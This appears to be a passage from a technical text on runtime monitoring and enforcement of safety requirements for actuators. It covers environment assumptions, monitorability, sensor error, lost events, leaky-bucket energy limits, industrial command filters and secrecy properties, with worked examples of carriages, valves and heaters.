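Without a limit on the person's speed, the checker can enforce "no contact while the carriage is moving" only by never letting the carriage move, which makes the carriage unusable. No checker on the motor can enforce the stricter requirement "no contact", even if the person never exceeds 1.6 m/s, because the person can walk into a stationary carriage, and the carriage can back away only until the rail ends.

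The limit on the person's speed is an *environment assumption*, a set *A* of traces that contains everything we assume the surroundings can do. The checker guarantees the property only for traces in *A*. The constant 50 km/h of the car ahead in the cruise-control example was also an environment assumption. The checker can't make such an assumption true, so somebody has to justify it, for instance by measuring how fast people move in the building or by putting up a fence.

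### What the surroundings could still do

Suppose the carriage is moving at 2 m/s and the person is 2.5 m away. The person may still stop or step aside, so this prefix isn't bad. But the carriage can no longer prevent a collision by itself, so a gate has to act without waiting to see what the person does.

*Reactive Safety* (Ehlers and Finkbeiner, 2011) defines a class of properties that distinguishes inputs, which the surroundings choose, from outputs, which the system chooses. It models a system as a tree that branches on every possible input and has an output at each node. The system meets a requirement only if every path through the tree does. A requirement is a *reactive safety property* if every system that violates it has a finite path such that any other system with the same path also violates it.

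Their example is a coffee machine with two rules:

□(coffee → ◯(failure ∨ ◇brew))  and  □(shutdown → ◯□¬brew)

A coffee machine might have to follow two rules. Once someone presses the coffee button, it must either signal a failure in the next step or eventually brew, and it must never brew again after someone presses the emergency shutdown. Together these rules are not a safety property in the ordinary sense, because a machine can break the first rule by putting off brewing forever without producing a bad prefix, which is a finite sequence of events after which the rules can no longer be satisfied.

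However, a machine that delays brewing can't guarantee both rules, since the user may press the shutdown in the meantime. The machine has therefore failed as soon as one step passes after a request without coffee or a failure signal. This holds even if the user never presses the shutdown and gets the coffee a minute later. That trace satisfies both rules, but the machine would have broken one of them if the user had pressed the shutdown before the coffee was brewed. Immediate brewing also avoids failure unless someone has already pressed the shutdown, although Ehlers and Finkbeiner write that only an immediate failure signal does.

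They prove that a requirement is a reactive safety property exactly when there is an ordinary safety property that holds on every path of a system if and only if the system meets the requirement. For the coffee machine, the engineer can replace the first rule with "brew or signal a failure in the next step" and check that with an ordinary monitor.

No such monitor can check certain requirements, for example that the carriage must respond differently to a "clear" signal than to a "person" signal. Two finite paths are enough to show a violation, but the machine only follows one of them.

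An algorithm can check whether a temporal formula is a reactive safety property, but in the worst case it takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length. Ehlers and Finkbeiner suggest using the algorithm to warn engineers about requirements that seem to allow a delay but don't.

The result also depends on what the designer assumes about the surroundings. If the designer assumes that nobody will ever press the shutdown button, the coffee machine can again delay brewing for any length of time, so no finite path can show that it will never brew.

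### Assumptions that make a verdict possible

Assumptions can also help a monitor that only gives verdicts. In *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, Henzinger and Saraç (2020) treat an assumption as a set of traces *A*. They call a property monitorable under *A* if every finite beginning of a trace in *A* can be extended, within *A*, to a point where either all continuations in *A* satisfy the property or all of them violate it. If *A* contains every trace, this is BLS monitorability.

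A monitor for □(open → ◇close) can never reach a verdict when any trace is possible. Henzinger and Saraç's main example, which concerns requests and acknowledgements, carries over to the valve. If we assume that a controller that sends "open" twice without a "close" in between has crashed and will never send "close" again, then the prefix "open, open" shows a violation. Since two "open" commands could follow any prefix, the rule is monitorable under this assumption. But if the controller sends one "open" and then nothing more, the monitor still reports "not yet known" while the tank overflows.

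*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) makes the same kind of rule monitorable by assuming instead that the required response occurs at most twice. For example, a valve might be closed by compressed air from a cylinder that holds only enough for two closures. If the valve opens again after the second closure, the monitor can report a violation immediately.

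Their method extends the construction with two automata, one for the formula φ and one for its negation. Each automaton now runs together with a model of the system, and the monitor keeps the set of combined states that fit the observations so far. The two sets determine one of four verdicts:

| States left for φ | States left for ¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| some | some | not yet known |
| some | none | satisfied, under the assumption |
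| none | some | violated, under the assumption |
| none | none | out of model: the system has broken the assumption |

Cimatti and colleagues built monitors for 55 common patterns of requirements, with and without the assumption about two responses. The assumption made eight patterns monitorable that had not been before. It also let the monitors for 15 patterns, including some of those eight, reach a verdict earlier on at least some random traces.

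They concede that this assumption may look artificial, and add a more realistic example from a bottling line. A belt carries bottles through three positions. Machines add one ingredient at the first position and another at the second, and every bottle at the third must contain both. No sensor detects a filling fault directly. In one simulated trace, a fault occurred at step 4, and an ordinary monitor reported the violation at step 10, when the faulty bottle had reached the third position. A monitor with a model of the line reported it at step 6, before the bottle had left the first position, because in the model a missed ingredient cannot be added later. If a worker tops up such bottles by hand, the early report is wrong.

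Assumptions can also reduce the memory a monitor needs. Suppose no station on a production line may pass on more parts than it has received. A monitor for the whole line needs a counter with no upper limit for each station. If another device enforces the rule at one station, the monitor can assume the rule holds there and needs one fewer counter. Henzinger and Saraç prove a general result of this form.

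### Assumptions that take a verdict away

A stronger assumption can also make a monitorable property unmonitorable. Suppose that a ventilator must never exceed a certain pressure and must keep delivering breaths:

□¬overpressure ∧ □◇breath

This rule is monitorable, because overpressure could follow any prefix and would violate it. If an engineer adds a relief valve and assumes that overpressure can't occur, only □◇breath remains to be monitored, and no finite observation can show whether it holds. Henzinger and Saraç give an abstract example with the same structure.

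The relief valve hasn't made the ventilator any worse. The monitor could only ever have reported overpressure, and the property counted as monitorable because overpressure was possible. Assuming that overpressure never happens reveals that the monitor could never check the breaths. Safety properties don't have this problem, because they remain safety properties under stronger assumptions, and Henzinger and Saraç prove that they are monitorable under each of them.

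Henzinger and Saraç also show that every property becomes a safety property under some assumption. One such assumption is the liveness part of the property's Alpern-Schneider decomposition. For the milling machine's rule, closed U stopped, we can assume that the spindle eventually stops. The monitor then only has to check that the guard stays closed until the spindle stops.

For □◇breath, the same construction produces □◇breath as the assumption. The engineer would then be assuming exactly what the patient needs, and the monitor would have nothing left to check. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a useful assumption exists. The constructed assumptions are also liveness properties, so they have no bad prefixes, and no monitor can detect that one has failed.

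### Readings with a known error

Sensors require assumptions too. If a position encoder on the carriage is accurate to within 0.05 m, a reading of 9.97 m means the carriage is between 9.92 and 10.02 m, so it may have passed the 10 m limit. A verdict is justified only if it holds for every trace that fits the readings. Bollig uses this condition to define an observer's knowledge as whatever is true in all executions of the system that would have produced the same observations.

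| Reading | Possible position | Has the carriage passed 10 m? |
|---|---|---|
| 9.90 m | 9.85–9.95 m | no |
| 9.97 m | 9.92–10.02 m | unknown |
| 10.06 m | 10.01–10.11 m | yes |

Further readings can settle the unknown case. If the carriage is standing still and the next reading is 9.93 m, its position must lie within the ranges for both readings, so it is between 9.92 and 9.98 m and has not passed the limit. A monitor can wait for such a reading, but a gate has to act on the next command immediately, so it must allow for the worst position in the range.

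The error matters much more if the checker must also calculate the speed from the encoder readings. Suppose the carriage coasts for one step of 0.1 s and the two readings differ by 0.20 m. Each reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 m, so the carriage has moved between 0.10 and 0.30 m, and its speed is between 1 and 3 m/s. Its stopping distance could be from 0.25 to 2.25 m.

Comparing readings over a longer time narrows the range of possible speeds. If the carriage coasts for ten steps and the readings differ by 2.00 m, the speed is between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, and the stopping distance is at most about 1.10 m. But this calculation depends on the plant model, because it assumes the carriage kept a constant speed for the whole second.

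The kind of sensor error also matters. If the encoder always reads 0.05 m too high, the error cancels out when the checker subtracts one reading from another, and the calculated speed is exact. An error that changes between readings doesn't cancel. "Accurate to within 0.05 m" could describe either kind of error, so a careful checker has to assume that the error can change.

For the person on the rail, suppose the carriage's speed is known to be 2 m/s and a distance sensor measures the gap to within 0.05 m. The smallest reading at which the carriage can continue for one more step is then the sum of four distances, each of which depends on its own assumptions.

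| What the distance allows for | Distance | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The carriage brakes to a stop | 1.00 m | The brakes deliver 2 m/s² |
| The person walks on during braking | 1.60 m | The person approaches at 1.6 m/s or less |
| Both move before the brakes respond | 0.36 m | The delay is at most 0.1 s, and the person keeps to the same limit |
| The sensor reads too high | 0.05 m | The error is at most 0.05 m |
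| **Total** | **3.01 m** | |

### Lost, repeated and reordered events

An event may also reach the monitor in the wrong form or not at all. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order, and drones whose lost telemetry causes spurious readings. Their logic describes four kinds of noise, in which an event disappears, arrives twice, swaps places with its neighbour or turns into a different event. They use it to study which properties are immune to a given kind of noise, and when a monitor's result over a noisy connection is trustworthy.

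The effects differ even between two simple rules for commands:

| Noise | Every acceleration is between −2 and +2 m/s² | No two "open" commands without a "close" between them |
|---|---|---|
| An event disappears | can hide a violation | can hide a violation or cause a false alarm |
| An event arrives twice | no effect | can cause a false alarm |
| Two neighbouring events swap places | no effect | can hide a violation or cause a false alarm |
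| An event turns into another | can hide a violation or cause a false alarm | can hide a violation or cause a false alarm |

If the connection's only fault is that it can lose events, an alarm about the acceleration rule is always correct, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the rule was followed. For the valve rule, neither an alarm nor its absence is reliable. For example, if the connection loses the middle event of "open, close, open", a correct sequence looks like a violation.

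Every command has to pass through the gate to reach the actuator, so a command that gets lost before the gate doesn't reach the actuator either. A monitor that only receives copies of the commands can miss one that the actuator receives. The gate can still miss changes in the surroundings if its sensor readings get lost.

### Faults that show late or never

Some events never appear in the readings, so a monitor has to infer them. Bollig calls a system *diagnosable* if, whenever a fault occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has. To apply his abstract examples to the tank, suppose a seal in the valve can crack, no sensor detects the crack itself, and the level normally stays at "middle".

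| What the sensor reports after the crack | Is the crack diagnosable? | Is there a limit on the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| "middle" once, then "high" forever | yes | yes |
| "middle" forever | no | – |
| "middle" any finite number of times, then "high" forever | yes | no |

In the last case, the water may leak for a week or a year before the monitor detects it, so a useful requirement needs a maximum delay, like the one for the ventilator's breaths.

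In another of Bollig's examples, the only sign of the fault is that the observer receives nothing for one step. A monitor can detect this gap only if it has a clock.

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) describes a monitor for requirements with real-valued times. It represents both the requirement and the assumptions as timed automata, which are automata with clocks. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues study how many events and how much time must pass before a monitor could give a verdict. An algorithm can calculate these bounds for requirements written as a certain type of deterministic timed automaton, but no algorithm can do so for a broad class of non-deterministic ones. If the bound is 10 s and the tank overflows after 5 s, the engineer knows before installation that the monitor will be too slow.

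### When an assumption fails

A guarantee that depends on an assumption no longer applies once the assumption is false, so monitoring the assumption as well seems sensible. The method of Cimatti and colleagues does this with its "out of model" verdict. Their *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (2021) extends the method to systems with infinitely many possible states.

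A "satisfied" or "violated" verdict is ordinarily permanent, but one that relies on an assumption can later change to "out of model". For example, a fire-extinguishing valve that opens by an explosive charge should be able to fire only once. If the requirement is that the valve never fires, the monitor reports "violated" when it does. The operator then resets the monitor to check the requirement afresh. Cimatti and colleagues' monitor keeps its record of the first firing through a reset, so it now reports "satisfied", because the charge is gone. If the valve somehow fires again, the monitor reports "out of model". Although an operator can then withdraw the earlier conclusion, a gate can't take back a command it has already let through.

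How much a warning helps depends on how much time is left. Suppose a fixed sensor measures the person's position on the rail every 0.1 s to within 0.05 m, and the monitor has to detect anyone moving faster than 1.6 m/s.

1. Over *n* steps, a person who keeps to the limit can appear to move up to 0.16*n* + 0.1 m, because both the first and the last reading may be wrong.
2. A person who runs at 3 m/s appears to move at least 0.3*n* − 0.1 m.
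3. The second number is larger from *n* = 2 onwards, so the monitor can be certain after 0.2 s.

If the runner starts 6 m away and the carriage coasts at 2 m/s, the gap is 5 m when the monitor raises the alarm. With the runner approaching at 3 m/s, the carriage needs a gap of 4 m to stop before they meet, so the alarm prevents a collision while the carriage is moving. If the runner starts 2.6 m away, the alarm can't prevent this. Even if the carriage starts braking when the person starts running, they collide after about 0.6 s, with the carriage still moving at 0.8 m/s.

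Smaller breaches take longer to detect but also have less effect. The monitor needs 2.1 s to confirm that someone is walking at 1.7 m/s, but that speed adds only 0.1 m to the required gap.

The best argument for monitoring assumptions is that most breaches probably happen when nobody is in danger. If people regularly run through the hall at 3 m/s while the carriage is parked, the engineer can see from the log that the limit of 1.6 m/s is wrong and raise it before anyone is hurt. A checker could also respond by itself, for example by using the 5 m/s limit for the rest of the day, but the carriage would then sometimes slow down or stop when it didn't need to.

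An assumption such as a clear rail can fail with no time left to respond. If a person steps out from behind a pillar 1 m in front of a carriage moving at 2 m/s, the carriage cannot stop in time, even if it brakes at the first sensor reading that shows the person. The system has to guard against this beforehand, with a barrier or a lower speed near pillars.

A sensor also can't reliably check its own accuracy. An encoder that counts a wheel's turns loses track of the position when the wheel slips, but its readings remain plausible. A second encoder can reveal some of these failures. If both are accurate to within 0.05 m, their readings can differ by at most 0.1 m, so a larger difference proves that at least one is wrong, though not which one. But if both count the turns of the same slipping wheel, they will agree and both be wrong. A laser that measures the distance to the wall doesn't depend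 on the wheel, so it would reveal the slip.

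## Common actuator requirements sorted by what their check needs

The requirements for a real machine usually mix limits on commands, limits on its physical state and rules about the people near it. An engineer can sort them with five questions.

1. Does each run meet or break the requirement by itself? If the answer depends on other runs, as it does for a failure rate, no checker can give a verdict on a single trace.
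2. Does every violation have a bad prefix? If not, the requirement needs a number, usually a deadline, before a checker can enforce it.
3. Which event completes the violation? A gate can refuse a command. If the last event is a tick or a sensor reading, the checker has to insert a command in time or refuse an earlier one.
4. Do the recorded commands and the clock settle the matter? If the requirement concerns a position or a temperature, the checker needs readings and a plant model, or a number that an engineer has worked out from such a model.
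5. Does the requirement depend on the surroundings? If so, the guarantee holds only under an assumption that somebody has to justify.

The answer to the third question can depend on what the actuator does when no command arrives, as with the valve that a spring closes. If a heater holds its last setting, it can exceed its energy limit without receiving another command. The table assumes that the heater switches off 0.1 s after each command, so only another command can make it exceed the limit, and a gate is enough.

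| Requirement | Class | Memory | Lookahead | Model or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value range: every acceleration lies between −2 and +2 m/s² | safety | none | none | none |
| Rate of change: successive accelerations differ by at most 0.5 m/s² | safety | one value | none | none |
| Interlock: a spindle starts only while its guard is shut | safety | one bit | none | the guard's sensor works |
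| Minimum rest: a motor's starts are at least 60 s apart | safety | one timer | none | none |
| Energy in a sliding window: a heater uses at most 10 kJ in any 10 s | safety | the last 99 commands | none | the heater draws the commanded power |
| Total dose: a pump gives a patient at most 50 doses of 1 mg | safety | a counter up to 50 | none | each command delivers 1 mg |
| Closing deadline: a valve receives "close" within 5 s of "open" | safety | one timer | none, if the checker can insert "close" | none |
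| Position limit: the carriage stays short of the wall | safety | the latest readings | until the carriage could stop | plant model |
| Distance from people: the carriage touches nobody while it moves | safety | the latest readings | until the carriage could stop | plant model and a limit on people's speed |
| Eventual return: a vehicle returns to base sooner or later | liveness | one timer and the latest readings | the way home | plant model of the battery, and a passable route |
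| Service infinitely often: a fan clears the fumes again and again | liveness | one timer | none, if the checker can start the fan | none |
| Long-run average: a heater averages at most 500 W | liveness | one number | none | the heater draws the commanded power |

No finite trace can violate the last three requirements, so a checker has to enforce a stricter rule with a numeric limit. The table lists what the stricter rule needs. For the fan, the rule could be a maximum gap of ten minutes. For the vehicle, it could be "back by 18:00", plus a battery rule. If the vehicle uses 1% of its charge every 50 m, it needs 20% to get home from 1 km away, and a gate should refuse any command that would leave it with less charge than it needs to get home. This keeps a return possible, but only an enforcer can make the vehicle turn round. The battery rule also forbids trips on which somebody would have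 brought a fresh battery, and it doesn't help if the vehicle has a puncture.

### Updating a rule one event at a time

The memory column is short because a checker rarely needs the whole history. Rosu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, shows that the safety properties are exactly the "always past" properties, which require the events so far to satisfy some condition at every moment. Even a deadline such as "close within three steps of a high reading" fits this form, since it can be restated as "at no moment has a high reading come three steps ago with no 'close' since".

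Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, turn temporal formulas about the past into small programs that process one event at a time. They developed the method at NASA to test Java programs. Their logic has operators such as "previously" and "since", and an interval operator [F, G), which holds if F was true at some moment and G has not been true from that moment until now. The program never has to search the past for that moment, because the operator obeys a simple rule:

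[F, G) holds now exactly when G is false now, and either F is true now or [F, G) held one step ago.

The spindle interlock is start → [shuts, opens), which means that whenever the spindle receives "start", the guard must have shut at some point and not opened since.

| Step | Event | [shuts, opens) one step ago | [shuts, opens) now | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guard shuts | no | yes | yes |
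| 2 | start | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | guard opens | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | start | no | no | no |

The program numbers the formula and all its parts and evaluates the smallest parts first. It keeps one array of bits for the previous step and one for the current step. The interlock has five parts, counting the whole formula, so the program stores ten bits for it, although only the value of the interval has to carry over from one step to the next. The time per event depends on the length of the formula, not on how long the machine has been running.

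Havelund and Roşu's program reports violations after they happen, so it needs a small change to work as a gate. The gate evaluates the formula as though the proposed command had already gone through. If the result is false, the gate refuses the command and discards the new bits, because the command never reached the machine. Otherwise, a gate that enforces the motor's minimum rest could restart its timer at every refused "start", and a controller that tries again every 30 s would never start the motor.

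The program also needs an assumption about what happened before it was switched on. Havelund and Roşu assume that everything had always been as it is in the first step, which is reasonable for a test but risky for a gate. Under that assumption, if a power cut wiped the gate's memory two seconds after the motor started, the gate would allow another start immediately. It is safer for the gate to begin as though the motor had just started, which delays the next start by at most a minute. The dose counter has no default that is safe and causes so little delay, so it should be kept in memory that survives a power cut.

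### Storing numbers

Separate true/false bits are clumsy for tracking quantities. A past-time formula for "no start in the last 60 steps" needs 60 nested uses of "previously", while a timer that counts to 60 needs only six bits.

For the rate limit, the checker has to store one number, the last command the motor received, not the last one the controller requested. Suppose the motor is at 0 m/s² and the controller requests 2 m/s² twice in a row. The checker blocks the first request because the change is too large. If it then compares the second request with the first, it finds no change and lets the motor jump from 0 to 2 m/s².

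A rate limit can also delay braking. Suppose the carriage is moving at 2 m/s and its last command was +2 m/s². If each command may differ from the last by only 0.5 m/s², full braking begins with the eighth command. By then the carriage has travelled 1.54 m, and it needs another 1 m to stop. Without the rate limit, it would have stopped within 1 m. The engineer should either exempt braking from the limit or include the delay in the plant model.

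Some safety properties need more memory the longer the machine runs. Schneider gives the example of a variable that must always equal the sum of its earlier values, which can grow without limit. He sees no sign that the policies people want to enforce in practice need much memory. The total dose requirement fits this view, because the pump's counter never has to go beyond 50.

### Sliding windows and leaky buckets

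An exact check of the heater's energy limit needs much more memory than the dose counter. With a command every 0.1 s, a 10 s window contains 100 commands. The checker can keep a running sum, but at each step it must subtract the command that leaves the window, so it has to store all 100.

The check needs to know when the heater used energy within the window, as well as the total. Suppose the heater ran at 2 kW for 5 s and was then off for 5 s. It would have used the same 10 kJ if it had been off first and then run. In the first case, a step at full power is about to leave the window, so the heater may run again immediately. In the second, it has to stay off for another 5 s.

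No cleverer encoding saves much. For example, if a heater is either off or at 2 kW, the limit allows 50 "on" steps in any 100.

1. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to arrange 50 "on" steps and 49 "off" steps, and all of them keep to the limit.
2. Take any two of these histories and find the most recent step at which they differ. Consider the window of 100 steps that begins there.
3. Fill the rest of that window with "off" steps followed by just enough "on" steps to exceed the limit for the history in which the heater was on at the differing step. The other history still keeps to the limit.
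4. An exact checker must therefore be in a different state after each history. This takes at least 96 bits, and simply storing the last 99 steps takes 99.

A modern chip can easily store 99 commands, but a limit on the energy used in any 24 hours, with the same time steps, would involve 864,000 commands.

A *leaky bucket*, which network engineers use to limit traffic, replaces all these samples with one number. Each step adds its energy *e* to the bucket, and a fixed amount *r* leaks out:

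*b*′ = max(0, *b* + *e* − *r*).

The gate blocks any command that would bring the level above the capacity *B*. Over *n* steps, the level rises by at least the energy used minus *nr*. The level can't rise by more than *B*, so the heater uses at most *B* + *nr* in any *n* steps. If *B* + 100*r* is 10 kJ, every sequence of commands the gate allows also satisfies the window rule.

The bucket is conservative, because it refuses some commands that the window rule allows.

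| Check | Time at full power after a long rest | Highest steady power |
|---|---|---|
| Exact window | 5.0 s | 1,000 W |
| Bucket with *B* = 2,000 J and *r* = 80 J | 1.6 s | 800 W |
| Bucket with *B* = 5,000 J and *r* = 50 J | 3.3 s | 500 W |

A larger capacity allows longer bursts but less steady power. Engineers often limit energy to prevent overheating, and a hot object loses heat gradually, whereas the window stops counting each joule after exactly 10 s. A bucket that leaks faster the fuller it is would be a simple thermal model, and might protect the heater better than the exact window.

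### Checkers for industrial devices

In many plants, an attacker who takes over one computer or user account can do almost anything with the machinery. In *Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* (2013), McLaughlin tried to limit what operators and controllers may do with each device. According to Lanotte and colleagues, his mechanism, C2, sits between the controller and the plant and examines the commands to the actuators. Its policies are stateful, so a decision can depend on earlier events, and they cover a device's mechanical limits and the behaviour of the devices around it.

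McLaughlin's C2 also takes measures to keep refusals from causing unsafe behaviour, because refusing a legitimate command that is slightly wrong could be more dangerous than the mistake. In tests on six representative control systems, the policy checks added less than 3.5% overhead and introduced no new unsafe behaviour. If that percentage applied to a 10 ms control cycle, the delay would be under 0.35 ms.

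*Domain Specific Stateful Filtering with Worst-Case Bandwidth* (Puys, Roch and Potet, 2016) describes a filter with fixed limits on memory and on the time per command. The filter stores the last known value of selected variables, such as whether a circuit breaker is open, and compares each new command with these values. Each comparison takes constant time, so an engineer can calculate the longest possible delay by adding up the times for all the rules. The filter can't apply a rule that depends on a variable until it has received a value for that variable, so the engineer has to choose a default.

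Puys and colleagues use the example of a disconnector, a switch that must not move while current flows through it because an electric arc would form. One breaker protects one side of it and two breakers protect the other. Their rule allows the disconnector to move only if the single breaker is open or both of the others are. They conclude that this makes the disconnector safe, but the rule restricts only commands to the disconnector. A controller could open the single breaker, order the disconnector to move, and close the breaker again before the movement ends. Preventing this requires a second rule that keeps the breaker open until the disconnector has had time to finish moving, so the check needs a timer.

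The filter's lack of timers is a serious gap, because Puys and colleagues motivate their work with the 2007 Aurora test, in which researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by rapidly opening and closing circuit breakers. One of the paper's sample rules forbids opening a breaker that is already open, but it allows alternating "open" and "close" commands at any speed. A minimum time between commands would prevent this rapid switching. The paper leaves limits on the number of commands per period to future work.

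Lanotte and colleagues do include time, which they count in control cycles. Their patterns can set deadlines, and can also require a command to continue or stay absent for a given number of cycles. One rule for the water-treatment plant keeps a pump off after its tank has run low, so that the pump doesn't run dry. Another keeps a valve closed long enough for the tank behind it to drain.

The engineer has to choose the number of cycles carefully. For the pump, Lanotte and colleagues use the shortest time in which the tank can fill. If the water flows in more slowly, the tank may still be nearly empty when the pump is allowed to start. To guarantee a full tank, the engineer has to use the longest filling time or a level sensor.

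Combining many timed rules in one automaton can take a long time. Lanotte and colleagues' algorithm has a time bound proportional to a power of the rules' total size, and each "and" between rules raises the exponent by one. This is because an automaton needs a state for every combination of timer values. Three timers with 60, 100 and 200 values have 1.2 million combinations, but a device can store them as three separate numbers in only 21 bits.

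### A limit on the probability of failure

The requirement "at most one run in a thousand ends in an overflow" fails the first question, but many runs together can provide evidence about it. If the true rate were one in a thousand or higher, the probability of seeing no overflow in 2,995 independent runs would be less than 5%. This evidence applies to the next run only if that run resembles the earlier ones, which nobody can assume if the controller changes its behaviour or an attacker has taken it over.

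A checker can enforce a risk budget instead. Suppose the tank overflows only when the valve sticks open, and tests show that the chance of sticking is at most 1 in 100,000 on each opening, regardless of what happened earlier. A run with at most 100 openings then has at most a 100 in 100,000, or 1 in 1,000, chance of an overflow. The limit of 100 openings per run is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with a counter.

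The gate will refuse the 101st opening even if the valve has worked perfectly all day. It also can't check the figure of one in 100,000. If wear doubles the true rate, the gate will still allow 100 openings, and the probability of an overflow may be twice the limit. If some openings are riskier than others, such as those made when the tank is nearly full, the gate can deduct more from the budget for them, but it then needs readings and a model of the tank.

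### What a machine's movements reveal

Suppose a motor opens the blinds of a house at 7:00 when the owner is home and leaves them shut when she is away. A burglar across the street can tell from the blinds whether the house is empty. The blinds leak this information only because the motor behaves differently when she is away. Neither behaviour is a problem by itself, since many people open their blinds at 7:00 and others keep them shut.

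Computer scientists call a requirement on a whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*. Secrecy is the standard example. Checking it requires comparing traces that differ in the secret, but a checker on the motor has access to only one trace per run.

Refusing commands can even create a leak. Schneider points out that a set of runs may keep a secret that a subset of those runs reveals. Suppose the controller opens the blinds on randomly chosen days, whether or not anyone is home, so a burglar learns nothing from them. If an engineer adds a gate that refuses "open" while the house is empty, open blinds prove that somebody is home. Safety properties don't have this problem, because removing runs can't violate them.

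The nearest enforceable rule is a fixed timetable, such as opening the blinds at 7:00 and closing them at 21:00 every day. The enforcer needs only a clock, and the blinds' movements then reveal nothing about the owner. The timetable also forbids changes that would have revealed nothing, such as closing the blinds when a hot day is forecast. The lights, the car in the drive, or a timetable that stops when the owner opens the blinds by hand can still reveal information about the owner.

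Engineers who can run the controller's program themselves have a less restrictive option, which is to run a copy that always receives the input "nobody at home" and send only that copy's commands to the motor. The blinds can then still react to the weather, but not to whether the owner is home. This requires much more than a local checker, and it still fails if another input, such as the indoor temperature, depends on her presence. Designers can achieve the same result by keeping the motor's controller disconnected from every sensor that could reveal her presence.

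### Average power over the long run

A long-run average is a property of single traces, so it passes the first test but fails the second. The requirement is that, for every level above 500 W, the average (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* eventually stays below that level, where *p*₁, *p*₂, … are the heater's power in successive steps. A monitor can never reach a verdict, because a heater that has run at 2 kW for ten years can still meet the requirement by staying off from now on, and one that has been off for ten years can still violate it.

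The second leaky bucket in the table enforces this average. It leaks 50 J per step, which is 500 W, and holds 5,000 J. Over any period of *T* seconds, the average power is at most 500 + 5,000/*T* watts. That allows an average of 1,000 W over 10 s but only about 501 W over an hour.

The bucket is much stricter than a limit on the long-run average. A heater that ran at 2 kW for one day in every eight would average 250 W, but the bucket would stop it after 3.3 s. A larger capacity permits longer bursts, and the engineer has to decide how long a burst the equipment can stand, which can't be worked out from the long-run average.

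The bucket never goes below zero, so a heater that has been off all night gets no credit for it. Without this floor, a fixed amount of memory would not be enough, because the stored balance could grow for as long as the heater was idle. The credit could also be dangerous. After eight hours off, a heater with a 500 W allowance would have built up 14.4 MJ of credit, enough to run at 2 kW for 2 hours and 40 minutes.

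Enforcing a minimum average requires an enforcer that can insert commands. If a greenhouse heater must average at least 300 W to keep out frost, refusing heating commands can only lower the average. An enforcer can track how far the heater has fallen behind and insert heating commands before the shortfall reaches a set limit. This does not guarantee that the plants survive, because that also depends on the weather.
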